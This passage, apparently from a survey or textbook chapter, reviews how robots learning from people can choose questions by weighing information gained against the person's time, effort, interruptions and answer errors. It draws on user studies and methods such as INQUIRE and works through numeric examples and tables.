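Giving a demonstration took seven times as long as answering a label query, but only 1.8 times as long in total, because the person had to watch the whole movement before labelling it. If a question about cell X takes as long as one of Simon's feature queries, 1.67 questions take 28 seconds and a demonstration takes 31, so the questions lose almost all of their large advantage.

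The average for feature queries includes a few people who did not understand the question, so the experimenter had to repeat it. Without them, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

A query that takes less time to answer can require more mental effort. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol et al., 2021) sorted interactions into four types (showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating) and compared them in a user study with two tasks. Evaluating was the most mentally demanding and the least usable. Showing and categorizing were the least mentally demanding, although showing a robot what to do usually takes longer than evaluating its behavior.

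### Which questions people find natural

In another experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had people ask the questions. Twelve participants watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to make an abstract sandwich, then asked the experimenter about the task before trying it. Each participant asked about 41 questions in 25 minutes. Of these, 82 per cent were about features, 14 per cent asked for a label and 4 per cent asked for a demonstration. Most (81 per cent) were yes-or-no questions. Participants often used objects or gestures to clarify their questions, such as holding up a green circle while asking whether the top one had to be green.

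Cakmak and Thomaz expected people to find it easy to answer the kinds of question that people themselves ask. The experiment with Simon only partly supported this. Thirteen of the 18 participants thought the feature queries were the smartest, and 11 thought the demonstration queries were the least smart. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The experiment always paired each kind of query with the same skill, so the rankings may partly reflect how people felt about pouring soda or adding salt.

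A yes or no can also leave out an important condition. One participant said that the right pouring height "depended". Another answered yes to a question about cereal but noted afterwards that the movement would work only with a full box. A robot that applies this yes to every box will spill cereal or fail to pour any when the box is half empty. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest letting robots interpret answers such as "sometimes".

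In one label query, Simon showed a valid way to pour cereal that no participant had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to guide into that position. A learner that treated undemonstrated movements as forbidden would have ruled it out. Answering the query took about three seconds and corrected an omission that more demonstrations from the same people might have repeated.

Cakmak and colleagues (2010) found in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* that people preferred a robot that asked questions to one that learned passively. They also thought it was more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach. But a constant stream of questions put people off, and *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* describes a proposal to let the teacher decide when the robot may ask.

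*Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019) compared three questioning strategies in a study with 26 people and a small humanoid robot. A standard strategy asked about whatever the robot was least certain of, a second took the teacher into account, and a third combined the two. The combined strategy was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing.

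Questions also affect what people think the robot has learned. A robot that asks only about what it still doesn't know can seem to have learned very little. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) therefore adds a second term to the score, which favours questions that reveal what the robot has already learned. If the person's preferences stay fixed and the answers are consistent with them, the robot asks more of these questions over time because it has less left to find out. A revealing question may teach the robot little, but it can help the person judge when to stop teaching.

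### Value minus cost

A learner can compare the benefit of a query with its burden if both are in the same units. For a query q, let

net(q) = n × VoI(q) − c(q),

where n is the number of times the learner expects to use the answer, VoI(q) is the average amount it saves each time, and c(q) is the cost to the person. The learner asks the query with the largest net value and stops when no query has a positive one.

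In the running example, the answer about X saves 1.33 steps a trip. If answering takes the person effort equivalent to 2 steps, the net value is −0.67 steps for one trip and 0.67 for two. The question is therefore worth asking only if the robot expects to make at least two such trips.

A common alternative is to divide a question's information gain by its cost. Suppose the robot expects to make two trips and could also ask the person to draw on a map the best permitted route from the new start, at a cost of 3 steps.

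| Query | Cost | Information gain (bits) | Bits per unit of cost | Saving over two trips | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is X forbidden? | 2 | 0.918 | 0.46 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Is Y forbidden? | 2 | 0.918 | 0.46 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Draw the route | 3 | 1.585 | 0.53 | 2.67 | −0.33 |

Ranking questions by information per unit of cost puts the drawing first, even though it costs more than it saves, and leaves the questions about X and Y tied, as information gain alone did. It also gives no stopping point, because the ratio stays above zero as long as there is anything left to learn. The ratio makes more sense when the person has set aside a fixed amount of time and the learner wants to learn as much as possible about the reward itself.

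To subtract the cost, someone has to decide how many of the robot's steps a minute of the person's time is worth. Combining cost with information gain requires a similar conversion. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a comparison method that multiplies each query's cost by a scale factor to make it comparable with the gain in bits. The method adds up the gain over all remaining tasks, much as the formula above multiplies by n, but it scores each question by its most informative answer instead of the average over possible answers. The question about X would then count as 1.585 bits instead of 0.918, so the robot would ask more often than the average benefit justifies.

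Averaging costs and benefits can be dangerous when the robot must never break the constraint. In the earlier case, X has a 2 per cent chance of being forbidden, and asking about it is worth 1.90 for a single trip. If asking costs 2, the robot would go through X without asking and accept the 2 per cent risk.

If X may be a hard constraint, the robot should instead not cross it without permission, so it can either go round or ask first. Going round takes 8 steps. Asking first takes the equivalent of 6.08 steps on average, counting the answer as 2, because X will almost certainly turn out to be allowed, so the question is now worth asking even for one trip.

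### INQUIRE

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose each query's type and content. The learner can ask for a demonstration, a correction to a trajectory it shows, a choice between two trajectories, or a rating of one trajectory as good or bad.

INQUIRE compares demonstrations, choices, corrections and good/bad ratings by treating every answer as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others. A demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all others from the same starting state. A choice accepts one of the two trajectories offered and rejects the other, and a correction accepts the new trajectory and rejects the one shown. "Good" accepts the trajectory shown and rejects all others, and "bad" does the reverse. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of each answer under each candidate reward, so the learner can calculate expected information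 gain the same way for all four types.

INQUIRE finds the best query of each type, divides its gain by the logarithm of that type's cost, and asks the query with the highest result. In the experiments, the costs were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice and 5 for a verdict.

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost makes differences in cost count for much less. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but its divisor is only 1.9 times as large. The logarithm also makes the ranking depend on the unit of cost. Suppose a demonstration would give 1.585 bits and a verdict 0.918. With natural logarithms and costs of 20 and 5, the demonstration scores 0.53 and the verdict 0.57, so INQUIRE selects the verdict. In units half the size, the costs become 40 and 10, the scores become 0.43 and 0.40, and INQUIRE selects the demonstration. Dividing by the cost itself would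 keep the ranking the same in any unit.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems: estimating eight unknown weights directly, solving a control problem, landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings. Each run had 20 queries. When all queries cost the same, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In the weight-estimation problem, where demonstrations were not available, it asked for corrections first and switched to comparisons after 14 to 18 queries. When costs differed, it asked for more verdicts, sometimes at the start.

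Averaged over the problems, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref, which always collects its demonstrations first, and better than learners restricted to one type of query. It also had the best average trade-off between the burden on the person answering and error in the learned reward. Its advantage was clearest when the learner had to make all its queries from the same state, because a second demonstration from there would be almost the same as the first. DemPref chose its comparisons by volume removal, so part of INQUIRE's lead over it may come from using information gain instead. The learner restricted to comparisons also used information gain, so comparing INQUIRE with that learner is a fairer test of the benefit of mixing query types.

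The simulated teacher always gave the best available answer, and the cost results use the same invented costs that guided INQUIRE's choices. Fitzgerald and colleagues present these costs only as an example. Koppol and colleagues found that showing was among the least demanding types, which suggests that mental effort alone would not justify giving demonstrations the highest cost.

### When to interrupt

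A question costs more if it arrives just after another one. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) models this with an interruption cost that starts high after each question and falls steadily to a minimum:

C = C_max − (C_max − C_min) × min(Δt / T, 1).

Δt is the time since the last question, and T is the time the cost takes to reach its minimum. The robot has a list of n goals the person may be pursuing. It asks a question when the entropy of its beliefs about them exceeds C × log n. Since log n is the highest entropy for n goals, C is the share of the maximum uncertainty that the robot tolerates before it interrupts.

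Suppose C falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 in the minute after a question, and the robot assigns four goals probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits, or 68 per cent of the maximum, so the robot waits 22 seconds, until C has fallen to 0.68, before asking again. If the four goals were equally likely, it would ask at once.

This rule depends on how uncertain the robot is, but not on whether an answer would help. After the robot in the X and Y example hears that X is forbidden, "X only" and "both" are equally likely, so its uncertainty is at the maximum for two hypotheses. With the same numbers, it would immediately ask about Y, even though Y doesn't affect its new route.

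Asking several questions together may be better if each interruption has its own cost. In the earlier example, the shortcut crosses U and V, each forbidden with probability 1/2, and both answers together are worth 1 step, while either one alone is worth nothing. Suppose each interruption costs 0.4 and each answer 0.2. Asking both questions together costs 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Asking about V only after hearing that U is allowed takes 1.5 interruptions and 1.5 answers on average, which costs 0.9. Asking both at once is better whenever an interruption costs more than an answer, as it does here. If an answer costs more, it is better to ask one at a time, because the first answer may make the second question unnecessary.

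Both plans are worth the effort they require, but a learner that looks only one question ahead would use neither. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) models questioning as a partially observable decision process, which can be used to describe longer plans. The state consists of the data collected so far and a reward function, the actions are queries, the observations are the person's answers, and the reward for each query is its benefit to the learner. In this framework, a designer could subtract the person's effort from the benefit, add waiting as an action, and credit the question about U for making the question about V worthwhile.

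Ijju claims that this framework can represent any active querying method, but reports no experiments. Ijju also notes that most research has focused on which queries to offer, and that few methods explicitly define the reward, which is where the burden on the person answering would be included.

### Learning when to ask from an expert

Someone has to decide how much weight to give learning progress, the remaining budget and the time since the last question. *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner* (Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova, 2019) used IRL to infer these weights from a person who was good at asking questions.

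Their learner had to recognise categories such as fruit and drinks in a kitchen where objects changed over time. At each turn, it could ask for an example of a category, the label of an object or a list of useful features, or it could ask nothing. An example or a feature list cost 2, a label cost 1 and asking nothing cost 0. The expert, one of the authors, conducted three questioning sessions with 30 turns and a budget of 15. They spread the questions out as the scene changed, asked for the useful features early on and mostly used the lowest-cost kind of query.

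Bullard and colleagues then tested the learned strategy with budgets of 25 or 500 and with 40 or 150 turns. On the main task, it ended with higher accuracy than all three rivals in three of the four conditions. With a budget of 25 and 150 turns, it only matched the best rival, which had no information about budgets.

With a large budget and plenty of time, the strategy asked 134 questions in one run, compared with 22 and 9 for two of the other strategies. Bullard and colleagues attribute most of its lead in this condition to the extra questions. The strategy therefore adapts to its limits, but it will ask many questions if the budget is large. The answers came from image datasets, so the tests don't show how a person would react to 134 questions.

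### Waiting for the next question

The person answering also has to wait while the learner chooses a question. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) reports a study in which 11 people each taught a simulated learner two tasks, landing a spacecraft and arranging pizza toppings. Generating new trajectories for one spacecraft question took minutes, so the learner chose from 2,200 stored trajectories instead.

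In simulations with new trajectories, the learner almost always requested demonstrations for the spacecraft task. With the shortcut of stored trajectories, it used a wider mix of queries but learned less well. A learner could also prepare its next question while the person is answering. This is practical for yes-or-no questions, which need only two versions of the next question, but not for demonstrations, which could follow many paths.

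### Wrong answers and tired people

A wrong answer is most harmful when the learner trusts it too much. Suppose the person answers the question about X wrongly 10 per cent of the time, but the robot assumes an error rate of 1 per cent. Entering X carries a penalty of 100 if it is forbidden, so the robot will take the 4-step route through X only if it estimates the chance that X is forbidden at below 4 per cent.

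| Error rate the robot assumes | Chance that X is forbidden after "allowed" | Route | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2 per cent | through X | 22.2 |
| 10 per cent | 18 per cent | round | 8 |

Over both possible answers, the overconfident robot has an expected cost of 13.2 steps per trip. Without asking, it would have gone round, with a cost of 8 steps. Asking therefore adds 5.2 steps, when it should have saved 1.33.

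If the robot knows the true error rate, it changes its route only after hearing "allowed" twice. The second "allowed" lowers the chance that X is forbidden to 2.4 per cent, which is low enough to justify the shortcut. If the robot repeats the question only after hearing "allowed", it needs 1.37 answers on average, at a cost of 2.73. The average saving is 0.44 per trip, so asking is worthwhile only if the robot expects at least seven trips, compared with two trips when the person is always right.

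This calculation assumes the two errors are independent. If the person has confused X with another cell, rewording the question or pointing to the cell may help more than repeating the question. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites work on making answers more accurate by telling people the context of a question or how uncertain the robot is.

A learner that models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational is overconfident when it sets β too high. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 20, one comparison between options that two candidate rewards rank oppositely, by the same margin, shifts its beliefs as far as ten matching answers should. INQUIRE used β = 20 for all four types of query, which suited its perfect teacher. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend investigating a separate β for each type, because the consequences of an error differ between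 types. A poor demonstration may still complete the task, but a wrong verdict can lead the learner to infer the opposite of what the person meant.

A β that is right at the start may also be too high by the end if the person gets tired. The learner could repeat an early question later to check for this, though this requires one more answer. A changed answer would be a reason to lower β or take a break, but the same answer would not prove that the person is right. It would also make sense to ask about the most dangerous constraints first, while the person is fresh.

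In the spacecraft task in Callaghan's study, one version of the learner improved quickly at first and then got worse over the course of ten queries. It had switched from corrections to comparisons, and Callaghan suggests that people's answers to the comparisons may have been hard to learn from. Tiredness could also explain the decline, but its effect can't be separated from that of the change in query type in this study.

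### Are the best questions the hardest?

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses information gain to steer the learner away from questions people find hard, because unreliable answers lower a question's score. A learner that has already settled the easy questions might otherwise ask the hardest ones. A question that splits the hypotheses evenly gives 1 bit if people always answer it correctly, but only 0.28 bits if they get it wrong 20 per cent of the time. The question about X splits the hypotheses less evenly but gives 0.65 bits if people get it wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the learner asks that one instead.

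This protection depends on how well the learner models human error. The Boltzmann rule makes the same prediction for a pair of car rides that differ only in speed as for a pair that differ in speed, comfort, route and distance to cyclists, provided the difference in return is the same for both pairs. Most people would probably find the second pair harder to judge, so the learner would overestimate how informative their answer is.

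Answering a question accurately may also take a person great effort, which information gain does not measure. In Callaghan's simulations of pizza arrangement with six features, a learner that weighted features the same way as its teacher scored 0.999 with demonstrations alone, 0.665 with comparisons and 0.186 with verdicts. Callaghan nevertheless warns against relying only on demonstrations, because the teacher's effort and frustration matter too. At the speeds Cakmak and Thomaz measured, a robot could get almost two verdicts in the time one demonstration takes. That would narrow a gap this large only if the learner gained a great deal from the extra verdicts, so demonstrations may well be worth the effort in a task like this, at least for people who can give good ones.
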